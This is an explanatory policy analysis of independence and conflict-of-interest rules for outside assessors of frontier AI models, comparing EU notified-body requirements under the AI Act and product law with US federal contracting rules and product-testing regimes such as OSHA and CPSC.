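# Independence rules for frontier AI assessors: the EU notified-body model and US contract conflict rules

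## Who assesses frontier models, and what independence means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that build these models, known as developers, run their own safety tests, and outside bodies increasingly check the models too. An assessor is an outside body that tests, audits or certifies a model or its developer's safety practices.

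Most assessors today work from public information and publicly available products. Brundage and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient, because an outsider can seldom tell under what exact conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. An assessor needs the developer's consent to see more. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the assessor has to reach an agreement with one of them, and everyone else then relies on the assessor's conclusions.

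Two existing sets of rules offer ways to keep that verdict impartial. EU product law bars certain certifiers from working on the kinds of products they certify. Under US procurement rules, officials look for conflicts of interest each time the government awards a contract. The EU certifiers do not assess frontier models, so applying their rule to frontier assessors would extend it to a new field.

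### Who hires the assessor

A government can test a model with its own staff or hire a contractor to do it, or the developer can hire an assessor on terms the two negotiate. News reports tend to describe all three as "independent testing", though the assessor answers to someone different in each case.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the US, to work out who should audit advanced AI. It defines independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, such as when the audited firm selects or pays the auditor. According to the paper, public bodies do well on independence because they work under public scrutiny, and they can obtain the security clearances and legal mandates needed to see sensitive material. Their weakness is capacity, because they hire slowly and tend to build expertise only where the public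 cares about the risk.

The EU has such a body in the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended Act article by article. The amended Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself and to request access to it, including its source code. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf, which is the contractor arrangement.

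An assessor that the government hires has a reason to do good work for the government if it wants the next contract. Stein and colleagues rate such auditors as potentially very independent, but say that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts in practice, for instance because they also sell consulting. An assessor that the developer hires has a reason to be lenient, since the developer also decides whom to hire next time. However, this private market can expand and adapt faster than a public tender.

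These ratings are idealised. Stein and colleagues took them from the auditing literature, and their case studies do not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight would handle governance audits, security audits and tests that need only a model's outputs. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or US might need hundreds of public employees for this.

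### Capture and its routes

An assessor is captured when its judgements come to serve the firms it assesses. This can happen gradually, without bribery or bad faith, if, for example, the assessor asks for fewer logs or words a finding so that the developer will agree to publish it. Several pressures lead to capture, and a rule that removes one may leave the others unchanged.

Self-review means assessing work that the assessor designed or advised on. Suppose a firm helps a developer write its safety policy, including the capability level that triggers extra safeguards, and a year later audits whether that level is sensible. If the firm criticized the level, it would be admitting that it gave bad advice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats the double role of auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest that may erode public trust in AI and in auditing.

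Ownership is a simpler conflict of interest. A researcher who leaves a developer, keeps the shares and then leads an outside test of its next model will lose money if the test delays the release. A developer or one of its investors can also own part of the assessor. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't remove the financial stake.

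The pressure that auditors of company accounts know best comes from fees, because the firm they examine also pays them. This pressure is worse for assessors of frontier models because there are so few developers. An accountancy firm that loses one client can look for another among thousands, but a specialist in testing frontier models that loses one developer may have lost a large share of its possible market. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that reduce this dependence, and for standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

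The hope of future work or jobs can bias people who receive no fee. A tester at a government institute, for example, may expect her next job to be at the company whose model she is testing. Of the routes to bias, this one most clearly affects government staff, since they have no clients to please. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves between industry and audit roles, in both directions.

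Assessors also rely on the developer for access and expertise, because it holds the model and the training records and employs most of the people who understand them. According to Brundage and colleagues, when developers do share non-public information, they usually use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of these researchers work at organisations that test frontier models, so they know these contracts at first hand and would also gain from better ones.

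An assessor with no financial conflict of interest can still depend on the developer for access. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A developer that controls what evidence the assessor can collect therefore influences the judgement. Part of this dependence is technical. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on the company's own information at the lower levels. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, a limit that stricter independence rules would not remove.

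Client dependence is an assessor's reliance on the firm it assesses for fees, hoped-for work, data and access, which it needs to keep operating. Self-review and ownership conflicts arise instead from what the assessor has done or owns. An assessor can give up consulting or sell its shares in the firm and still be an assessor, but it cannot assess a model without access to it.

### Two approaches to independence

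A standing rule is an independence condition that an assessor must meet at all times to hold its status, whoever the client is. The EU applies one to notified bodies, which carry out conformity assessments, the procedures that show a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. In each member state, a national notifying authority designates these bodies and monitors them afterwards. A notified body must not design, make, market or consult on the kind of product it certifies, so an organisation that designs such products fails the condition even if it has never worked for the client.

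US agencies check for conflicts of interest one contract at a time. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer looks for an organizational conflict of interest, meaning other interests or roles of the contractor that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The same firm may pass for one contract and fail for another, and the officer may be able to manage a conflict by attaching conditions instead of rejecting the firm. This process applies only when the government is the buyer, so no contracting officer checks for conflicts when a developer hires an assessor privately.

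### Why notified bodies do not assess frontier models

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a product that somebody puts to use, while a general-purpose model is a component on which many systems can run. Notified bodies assess only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not assess models.

They include three kinds of biometric system: remote biometric identification, software that sorts people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider, the Act's term for the company that places the system on the market, may assess such a system internally if it has applied the official technical standards. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body, which it may normally choose itself. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities,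 or for EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Notified bodies also assess AI in products that already need third-party assessment under EU product law, such as medical devices, lifts or pressure equipment. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that adding AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer rely on technical standards instead, the manufacturer may still do so, provided it also applies standards or official specifications that cover the AI requirements. For the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

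A frontier model on its own does not belong to any of these groups. The Commission has exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Act does not provide for notified bodies to certify such models. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to more high-risk uses, taking into account whether notified bodies have the capacity, but this power applies only to systems, not to models.

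Two provisions of the 2026 amendment could suggest that notified bodies can certify general-purpose models. One is a list of codes describing what a notified body is competent to assess, which has an entry for generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models. That entry describes a technology and goes together with a code for a biometric system or a regulated product. It does not allow a notified body to certify the underlying model.

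The other provision concerns high-risk systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. Systems tied to regulated products are exempt, so the arrangement covers only biometric ones. A notified body could therefore assess a frontier developer's emotion-recognition product while the AI Office remained responsible for the model inside it. The developer pays the notified body directly but does not choose it, so the law distinguishes a government's contractor from a developer's less clearly than Stein and colleagues' categories do.

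The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Designation and monitoring of notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
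| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, including biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The independence rule for notified bodies already applies, but the requirements they will check do not bind anyone before December 2027. The AI Act's version of the standing independence rule therefore has almost no track record. Evidence on how such rules perform has to come from older product law and other industries, and the less those cases resemble frontier AI, the weaker the inference.

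### What a rule has to achieve

An independence rule is best judged by checking, for each route to capture, whether the rule closes it. A ban on consulting prevents self-review, for example, but an assessor that never consults may still depend on a single developer's fees. It also matters whether a rule removes a pressure or only reveals it, and whether it covers all three hiring arrangements or only one. A strict rule for government contractors does little for the public if developers hire most of the assessors.

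A rule must also leave enough competent assessors eligible. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges for frontier auditing. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the developers, so a long cooling-off period or a broad ban on consulting would exclude some of the people an assessor most needs to hire. The EU has already had a similar problem. When the European Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, it reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies for systems far more ordinary than frontier models.

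Stein and colleagues argue, however, that slow growth in auditing capacity is more tolerable in a concentrated industry, where there are fewer firms to audit. With only a few frontier developers, a small number of very good assessors might be enough. But a regulator that depends on two qualified assessors will hesitate to strike one of them off, and this weakens a standing rule, which gets its force from the threat that an assessor will lose its status.

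## Standing independence rules for notified bodies and product testers

Article 31 of the AI Act lists the conditions that every notified body must meet. It covers only high-risk AI systems, so a legislature would need a new rule to apply these conditions to assessors of frontier models, and could copy some clauses, fix others and drop the rest. Lawmakers took most of the clauses from a general template for EU product laws and from the law on medical devices. Comparing the versions shows where the AI Act's wording is loose.

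### What Article 31 requires

The European Commission's *Article 31* page gives the text as of the latest amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. That amendment changed several neighbouring provisions but none of the article's twelve paragraphs.

Paragraph 4 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. A competitor that controlled the body could delay a certificate or learn how the product works. The Act defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. An airport that has ordered a face-recognition system therefore cannot own the body that certifies that system. An investment fund with shares in the provider is not an operator, and neither is a company that only sells the provider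 computing power. Frontier developers rely heavily on outside investors and cloud companies, so a rule for their assessors would need to name both.

Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top management and the staff who carry out assessments from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing anyone who is. It also bars them from any other activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, and specifically mentions consultancy. This clause prevents self-review, but it applies only to current activities. An engineer who left a provider last month could assess that provider's product this month, unless the body's own procedures prevent it.

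Paragraph 6 requires the body to document and implement a structure and procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout its organisation, staff and assessments. The Act does not prescribe their content. One body might keep a register of staff shareholdings and forbid the person who sells a contract from signing the certificate, while another might adopt a two-page policy. Either way, the notifying authority can check the body's conduct against what it has documented.

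Article 31(9) requires a notified body to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum sum. The insurance gives the body a financial reason to be careful only if an injured person can establish that the body is liable, and Article 31 gives injured people no right to claim against it.

Paragraph 11 is about competence, but it also affects independence, because a notified body without expert staff would have to accept the provider's explanations. The body must have enough expertise of its own to judge work that outsiders do for it, and must always have staff available who know the relevant types of AI system and data. This may be the hardest condition to meet for frontier models, since so many of the people with the right knowledge work for the developers.

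The secrecy clause in paragraph 7 would be a poor fit for frontier assessors. It requires a body's staff to keep everything they learn in their work secret, except from the notifying authorities. That suits a system in which the public sees a certificate and an authority can look at the file. Outside tests of frontier models are useful largely because other people can read the findings, so a legislature that copied the clause unchanged would lose much of that benefit.

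### Which systems the ban covers

Paragraph 5 refers to high-risk AI systems in general, not just those the body assesses. On a literal reading, a body that certifies emotion-recognition software would break the rule if it used an AI tool to screen its own job applicants, because recruitment tools are also high-risk. Paragraph 4 allows a body to use systems it needs for its operations, but this exception mentions only systems that have been assessed.

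Decision No 768/2008/EC, the EU's 2008 template for product laws, suggests a narrower reading of the AI Act's ban. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Act builds on this template. Article R17 of the Decision bars a certifier from being the designer, manufacturer, supplier, owner or user of the products it assesses, and from direct involvement in making or marketing them. The AI Act's drafters shortened this wording and lost the words that tied the ban to the assessed products. Annex VII of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation takes a middle position, banning involvement in the design and marketing of devices for which the body holds a designation.

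The middle position is probably the best reading of the AI Act too. It prevents a notified body from certifying a kind of system that it also sells, even when the system under assessment comes from an unconnected provider, but it allows the body to use an unrelated recruitment tool. A court might still follow the broader wording. The sentence on consultancy is narrower in any case, because it refers to conflicts with the activities for which the body is notified. The Commission could settle the point in guidance. A document on IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, lists guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies among those meant to support the Act.

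The choice of reading would matter more for frontier models. An organisation that tests them may use one model to grade another's answers, or build software around a model to find out how much it can do. A ban on any "use" or "development" of frontier models would prohibit both. A frontier rule would have to distinguish building a test from building the product, which is harder than for lifts.

### Competing clients

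Paragraph 4 also leaves unclear whether a body can be independent of a company that pays it fees. Suppose two companies sell rival face-recognition systems and want certificates from the same body. While the body assesses company A, it must be independent of company B, which also pays it fees. If accepting fees destroys independence, the body can serve only one company in each market. Lawmakers can hardly have meant this, since the Act lets most providers of biometric systems choose any notified body.

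Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation contains almost the same requirement but adds that a body may assess competing manufacturers. The AI Act includes the requirement without stating that permission. A body can presumably still assess two competitors as long as neither owns or controls it, because the system would barely function otherwise.

That answer works only if "independent" refers to ownership, control and similar ties, and not to ordinary fees. On that reading, paragraph 4 does not address a body's reliance on the provider's fees either. But the strict reading, which counts fees as well, would be worse for frontier AI. The few developers all compete with one another, so an assessor could have only one of them as a client and would depend on that client for all its fee income.

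### The missing rule on pay

Unlike Article 31, the 2008 template prohibits certifiers from basing the pay of their top management and assessors on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. An assessor who earns a bonus for each certificate has a reason to hurry and to approve. Many product laws repeat the rule, including those on lifts and radio equipment. Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation keeps the part about results and extends it to subcontractors.

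No other provision on notified bodies in Osborne Clarke's article-by-article text of the AI Act fills the gap. The drafters also omitted the template's requirement that assessors be free from financial pressures and inducements. Article 31(10) keeps only the adjacent wording on professional integrity and competence.

| Subject | Template of 2008, Article R17 | Medical Device Regulation, Annex VII | AI Act, Article 31 |
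|---|---|---|---|
| Designing, making or marketing | Banned for products the body assesses | Banned for devices covered by its designation | Banned for "high-risk AI systems" |
| Assessing competing clients | No specific rule | Allowed | Independence from competitors, no stated permission |
| Links to a consulting firm | Subsidiaries and subcontractors may not affect impartiality | Banned if the firm advises the body's clients on the devices | No specific rule |
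| Staff who come from a client | No specific rule | Three years before they may work on that client | No specific rule |
| Pay of managers and assessors | Independent of number and results | Independent of results | No specific rule |

Despite the omission, a body that certifies AI in a lift is still subject to the pay rule in the lifts law, because the AI requirements form part of the same assessment. A body that assesses only biometric systems is not subject to a second law of this kind. Its notifying authority could object that a bonus for each certificate is incompatible with the impartiality procedures in paragraph 6, but it would have to argue the point instead of citing a ban.

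A frontier rule could easily restore the clause, but it protects only the judgement of individual employees. The employer still earns more when clients return, and managers know this even when their own salaries are fixed.

The medical-device rules are the strictest of the three. EU lawmakers adopted them after a scandal over faulty breast implants, and they cover routes to capture that the template does not address, above all former employees and sister companies. Sister companies matter because large groups dominate the certification business. DEKRA, for example, has about 48,000 employees. Article 31 of the AI Act names the body, its top management and its assessors, but not its parent company or the parent's other subsidiaries. If a sister company advised a provider on the system that the body was assessing, the authority would have to rely on the general wording about conflicting activities.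 Annex VII of the medical-device rules still allows a body to exchange technical information with a manufacturer that has applied for assessment, and to run general training courses.

### What accreditation adds

Authorities usually rely on accreditation to check whether a body meets such general conditions. A national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority, attests that the certifier meets an international standard. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, describe accreditation as the preferred way for a notified body to show its technical competence. Under Article 32, a certifier that meets a standard whose reference the EU has officially published is presumed to meet the Article 31 requirements that the standard covers.

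Neither the EU nor the member states have set a standard for bodies that assess biometric systems. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, which is for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The recommendation is not binding, but it shows what an accredited body will probably have to do.

ISO/IEC 17065 is more concrete than Article 31 in several respects. Its 2012 edition requires a certifier to check continually for risks to its impartiality, including risks from ownership, finances and contracts. The certifier may not offer its clients consultancy, which the standard defines as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. It may therefore explain why a product failed, but may not design the repair. People who have consulted on a product must stay out of the decision on it for a set period,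 often two years. The certifier must also have a mechanism for a balanced group of interested parties to oversee its impartiality.

Not every conflict disqualifies a certifier under the standard, though. A certifier that finds a risk to its impartiality has to show how it eliminates or minimises that risk. So even a standing rule involves case-by-case judgement, initially by the certifier itself.

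ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, goes further. The 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies are separate from everyone who makes, sells or uses what they inspect, as a notified body has to be. Type B bodies are units that inspect only for the organisation they belong to. Type C bodies may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies the inspected items, if safeguards separate inspection from that other work. The standard also forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, which comes close to the rule missing from the AI Act.

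The applicable standard depends on the product that contains the AI. Jacobs and colleagues matched the EU's product laws with the accreditation association's recommendations. They found that ISO/IEC 17065 is the usual choice, but the association prefers ISO/IEC 17020 in three cases and a standard for auditors of management systems in several others. Two bodies that check the same AI requirements may therefore have shown their independence under different standards. A single standard for frontier assessors would avoid this, but none exists yet.

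### How a body gains and loses its status

A certifier applies to the notifying authority in the member state where it is established. It describes the work and the types of AI system it claims competence in, and attaches its accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other documentary evidence. If the authority concludes that the applicant meets Article 31, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the authorisation is justified.

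The notifying authority must also follow independence rules. It may not carry out conformity assessments or sell consultancy, and the officials who examine an applicant may not decide whether to notify it. Because a designation is valid throughout the EU, a certification group can establish its AI business in the member state with the most accommodating authority. The main check on this is the right of other governments to object.

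After designation, the body must keep its documents up to date and give the authority whatever it needs for monitoring, including providers' documents. On request, it must also report any other activity it performs, so the authority can check whether it has started consulting. The Act requires regular monitoring but sets no interval. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted, provided for a check at least once a year and a complete reassessment every few years.

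A notified body could avoid the rule by subcontracting, so the Act extends Article 31 to subcontractors and to subsidiaries that do part of the work. The notified body must inform the authority, take full responsibility for the results and publish a list of its subsidiaries. It may subcontract only if the provider agrees, which is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets in a biometric system. In a frontier assessment, however, the same clause would let a developer veto the outside specialist an assessor wanted to use, for example to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

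If the authority has sufficient reason to think a body no longer meets Article 31, it must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body must tell its clients of the change within 10 days. Within three months, the authority must report on the consequences for existing certificates. It must also require the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates that should not have been issued.

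The other certificates can remain valid for nine months after a withdrawal if the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. That authority can grant extensions of three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. These provisions protect providers that did nothing wrong, and they make the penalty easier to use because certified systems can stay on the market when one body loses its status. But they only work if another body is willing and able to take over, and with only two or three qualified assessors of frontier models, there could easily be none.

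A national authority may hesitate to act against a large domestic certifier, so the Commission can itself investigate a notified body and ask the member state to correct the problem. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. On paper, this is the strongest part of the notified-body model. When a developer hires an assessor privately, the developer can end the contract, but no public authority can bar the assessor from doing such work for others.

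### The 2026 amendment and the first designations

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the designation process for notified bodies but left the independence conditions alone. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for such a procedure. Bodies already designated under a product law can also use the procedure, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once for the AI Act. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which set out the lawmakers' reasons, describe this as a way to speed up designation while "maintaining the same level of scrutiny".

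Under a transitional arrangement, existing product-law bodies can assess high-risk AI in their own field before they hold an AI Act designation, provided an authority has already checked them against paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11 of Article 31. Those paragraphs include the independence and competence conditions but not the impartiality procedures in paragraph 6. The bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

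According to the recitals, the transitional power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself only sets a date by which the bodies must apply. If the recitals are right, the power will expire about six months before the AI requirements for regulated products take effect in August 2028. A body that applies just before the deadline may then have to wait for its designation before it can do the work.

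The official count of designations comes from the list of notified bodies that the Commission must publish and keep up to date, with each body's identification number and field of work. Certifiers' announcements are not a reliable substitute. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it was the first accredited certification body for AI biometric systems under the Act, and that it could now conduct conformity assessments of all three kinds. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it, but accreditation is only evidence supporting an application for designation. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in *Notification* that a body may perform conformity assessments under the AI Act only once a notifying authority has designated it and informed the Commission and the other member states.

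Many countries had not yet appointed the authority that should do this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, found in June 2026 that nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices products after they go on sale. Twelve had done part of the work or had legislation pending, and six had appointed neither. The deadline for appointing both was 2 August 2025. The Netherlands, where DEKRA obtained its accreditation, published draft legislation naming its authorities only in April 2026.

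The delay matters less for product-law bodies, because authorities that already supervise them can often take on the new task, as the Bundesnetzagentur does for radio equipment. It matters more for new entrants and for bodies that want to assess only biometric systems. Even these bodies could build on decades of practice in product certification, which assessors of frontier models could not.

### The provider chooses and pays

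The provider of a biometric system "may choose any of the notified bodies", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, and then pays the one it picks. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies with contractual ties to the providers. Article 31 does not prevent this, and it makes the problem slightly worse because it does not mention pay or financial pressure.

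The Act restricts shopping around for a notified body. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. A body that refuses a certificate must inform the others, so they will know about the refusal if the provider applies to them. A provider that expects to fail may be able to avoid this by withdrawing its application before the decision, because the duty to inform covers refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates but does not clearly extend to withdrawn applications. The Medical Device Regulation requires bodies to report withdrawn applications as well.

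An assessor's independence also depends on how often the provider chooses who does the assessment. A certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A frontier developer may release several models a year. If each needed an assessment, the developer could reward or punish its assessor every few months by rehiring or replacing it.

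For biometric systems that a developer builds on its own model, the Commission picks the notified body and the developer only pays it. This exception would be a more useful precedent for frontier models, because a developer's fees give it much less influence when it cannot choose the assessor. The arrangement needs no public money, and the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect if the body performs badly.

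### Product testers in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, has also had a standing independence rule for decades. For certain equipment, much of it electrical, employers must use products that a nationally recognised testing laboratory has approved. To be recognised under OSHA's regulation, 29 CFR 1910.7, a laboratory must be completely independent of employers subject to the equipment requirements and of any manufacturer or vendor of the equipment it tests. It must also have the necessary skills and equipment, inspect factories to check that later units match the tested one, and handle complaints fairly.

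OSHA's system closely resembles the EU model. OSHA recognises a private laboratory for particular test standards, audits it and can revoke the recognition. The independence condition refers to the equipment under test, as the EU's 2008 template does, and so avoids the AI Act's ambiguity. The system also shares the EU model's weakness that the manufacturer selects and pays the laboratory.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees toys and other household goods, applies a softer rule. Since 2008, US law has required third-party tests for children's products in laboratories that the CPSC has accepted, but a manufacturer may own the laboratory. A laboratory is called "firewalled" if a manufacturer owns it, or if it tests the children's products of a manufacturer that holds a stake of 10 percent or more in it.

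The CPSC can accept a firewalled laboratory only after formally finding that its tests will protect consumers at least as well as those of an independent laboratory. The laboratory must have procedures that protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else. It must notify the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts to the CPSC confidentially. Article 31 of the AI Act contains no comparable duty to report pressure from a client.

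The CPSC's approach is still a standing rule, because a laboratory must meet the conditions for as long as it keeps its status. But it allows a conflict of interest that OSHA and the EU would treat as disqualifying, and tries to contain it. This might look attractive for frontier AI because the developers' own experts could do the testing. A government could accept a developer's own test laboratory if the company separated it from the rest of its business and gave its staff a confidential way to report to the regulator.

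A firewall is easier to trust when outsiders can check the results, which is harder for frontier models than for toys. If a firewalled laboratory passes a toy with too much lead in the paint, a competitor, a consumer group or the CPSC can buy the toy and repeat the test. Outsiders would usually need the developer's permission to check results for a frontier model, because they cannot buy its training records or the version the developer tested before adding safeguards. The duty to report pressure is therefore the CPSC condition most worth copying, and it could be added to an EU-style ban on ownership as easily as to a firewall.

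## US conflict rules applied contract by contract

Article 31 of the AI Act requires an organisation to be independent before it can certify high-risk systems. US federal agencies instead check for conflicts of interest for each contract, under *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The subpart covers contracts with companies and non-profits for any kind of work, so it would apply if an agency hired an assessor to test a frontier model. It does not mention AI, and the frontier examples below are hypothetical.

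### How a contracting officer handles a conflict

Contracting officers should look for conflicts as early as they can while the agency is planning a purchase, with help from lawyers and technical specialists. For information about possible bidders, they should look first in government files and outside sources such as business registers. This search would miss a lot in frontier AI because assessors and developers usually keep their contracts private. Officers can also consider what bidders disclose, but the FAR has no standard clause requiring bidders to name their other clients, so each agency has to write its own.

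A contracting officer who finds a significant potential conflict must, before inviting bids, send the chief of the contracting office a written analysis, a recommended solution and draft wording for the invitation. The chief weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the government and the bidders, and can approve, change or reject the plan. The invitation then describes the conflict and any limit on the winner's later work, so an assessor can work out in advance how much private business it would lose by winning the contract.

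The officer may avoid, neutralise or mitigate a conflict. The subpart does not define these terms, and they overlap. For example, an agency hiring a firm to test a developer's new model could avoid a conflict by excluding every firm that advises the developer. It could neutralise one by forbidding the winner to take advisory work from the developer until a year after the contract ends, so that the winner has no hope of being rewarded for a lenient result. It could mitigate one by hiring a second assessor to repeat the most important tests, so that a lenient result would stand out. If none of this is practical, a senior official can waive the rules in writing on the ground that applying them would not be in the government's interest.

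The procedure favours the bidder. A contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict of interest that cannot be avoided or mitigated, and must give the firm reasons and a chance to respond before withholding the award. A would-be notified body, by contrast, has to show that it meets the conditions before it can start work. Under the FAR, officers should also avoid unnecessary delay and paperwork, and they have to document their judgement formally only if a substantive issue arises. A losing bidder can protest against the award, which gives rivals a reason to look for conflicts the officer missed, but in a field with very few assessors there may be no losing bidder.

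Any restriction on the contractor's future work must have a fixed term that ends on a set date or at an identifiable event. The term may last as long as the system the contractor worked on, which could be decades for a submarine but perhaps less than a year for a frontier model that its developer soon replaces. A contracting officer who wanted a useful restriction on an assessor would therefore do better to set a date.

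### The three categories of conflict

Subpart 9.5 guards against conflicting roles and unfair competitive advantage. A 2022 law divides these conflicts into impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. Federal agencies proposed definitions of all three in the Federal Register in January 2025 (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). The definitions are still a proposal, but they help explain what each category means.

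A contractor has impaired objectivity if its own interests, or an affiliate's, give it an incentive to bias its advice to the government. For example, an agency might hire an assessor to find out whether a model helps users make biological weapons, while the assessor's sister company sells the developer advice on safeguards against this. A finding that the model does help would embarrass the sister company and might lose it a client. Because the definition includes affiliates, it would cover the corporate groups that Article 31 does not mention.

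Biased ground rules arise when a contractor's work for the government lets it influence the terms of a later competition. Suppose an agency pays a firm to write the technical requirements for a large programme of cybersecurity tests on frontier models. Even without bad intent, the firm could describe the kind of test it knows best and so make its own software the only product that qualifies. Subpart 9.5 normally bars a firm that helped prepare such a work statement from supplying the services, unless the firm is the only source, it took part in the development and design work, or more than one contractor helped prepare the statement. In a field this small, the agency could often rely on one of these exceptions.

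A contractor has unequal access to information when it has government-provided information that other bidders lack and that may help it win. For example, an assessor that ran last year's tests might have seen the agency's budget for next year or a rival's confidential price. But the proposal treats what an incumbent learned by doing the work as a natural advantage, which is not unfair in itself. This matters for frontier testing, where an agency would want to rehire people who already know how to run difficult tests.

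Of the three conflicts, impaired objectivity most directly affects whether a test result can be trusted. The rules on the other two mainly protect competitors and the government's interest in a fair price, although badly biased requirements could also produce a weak test. A firewall, which keeps confidential information away from the staff preparing a bid, can deal with unequal access to information. It does much less for objectivity, because the managers on both sides still know which client brings in the most money.

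Subpart 9.5 also requires a contractor that receives another company's proprietary information while advising the government to agree with that company to protect the information and use it only for the intended purpose. An assessor that examined a developer's unreleased model would therefore probably sign an agreement with the developer, even though the government was its client. The contracting officer must obtain a copy, so at least one public official would know the terms. But the developer could use the negotiation to narrow what the assessor may report.

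### Contractors that evaluate their own products or a rival's

Under the FAR, a contractor may not evaluate its own offers to the government, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". This is the closest the FAR comes to the EU rule that notified bodies may not certify products they make. It is much more permissive, because a contractor that makes the kind of product under evaluation can still get the work if the contracting officer is satisfied with the safeguards.

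Suppose an agency plans to buy an AI model for its analysts and wants technical help comparing the bids. A developer's evaluation team might be the best qualified, but it would be scoring the developer's rivals, and the developer's own model if the developer is also bidding. The agency could ask the team to run only tests with fixed scoring rules and have its own staff repeat a sample. These precautions would be reasonable for a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge, but weaker for tests where the result depends on how hard the tester tries, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

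The provision covers only the evaluation of offers, which are bids to sell something to the government. It does not apply directly when an agency commissions a safety test of a model it does not plan to buy, because no one has made such an offer. The contracting officer would have to use the general principle against conflicting roles, which also covers situations the specific rules and examples leave out.

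One of the subpart's examples fits safety testing better. In it, an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help develop a system for evaluating licence applications and to help process them. The contractor should be barred from consulting for any applicant during the contract and for a reasonable period afterwards. The US government does not license frontier models in this way, but an assessor that tested models for an agency while advising their developers would have much the same conflict. The example restricts only consulting, so it is unclear whether the contractor could run tests for an applicant, which is work that many frontier assessors rely on for income.

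### A reform that has not arrived

The January 2025 proposal was the second attempt in 15 years to rewrite these rules. Federal agencies published the first in 2011 and withdrew it in 2021. Congress then passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022, after it emerged that the consultancy McKinsey had advised the Food and Drug Administration while also working for opioid manufacturers. The Act requires the FAR Council, the officials who maintain the regulation, to define the three categories, give examples and provide clauses that agencies can adapt.

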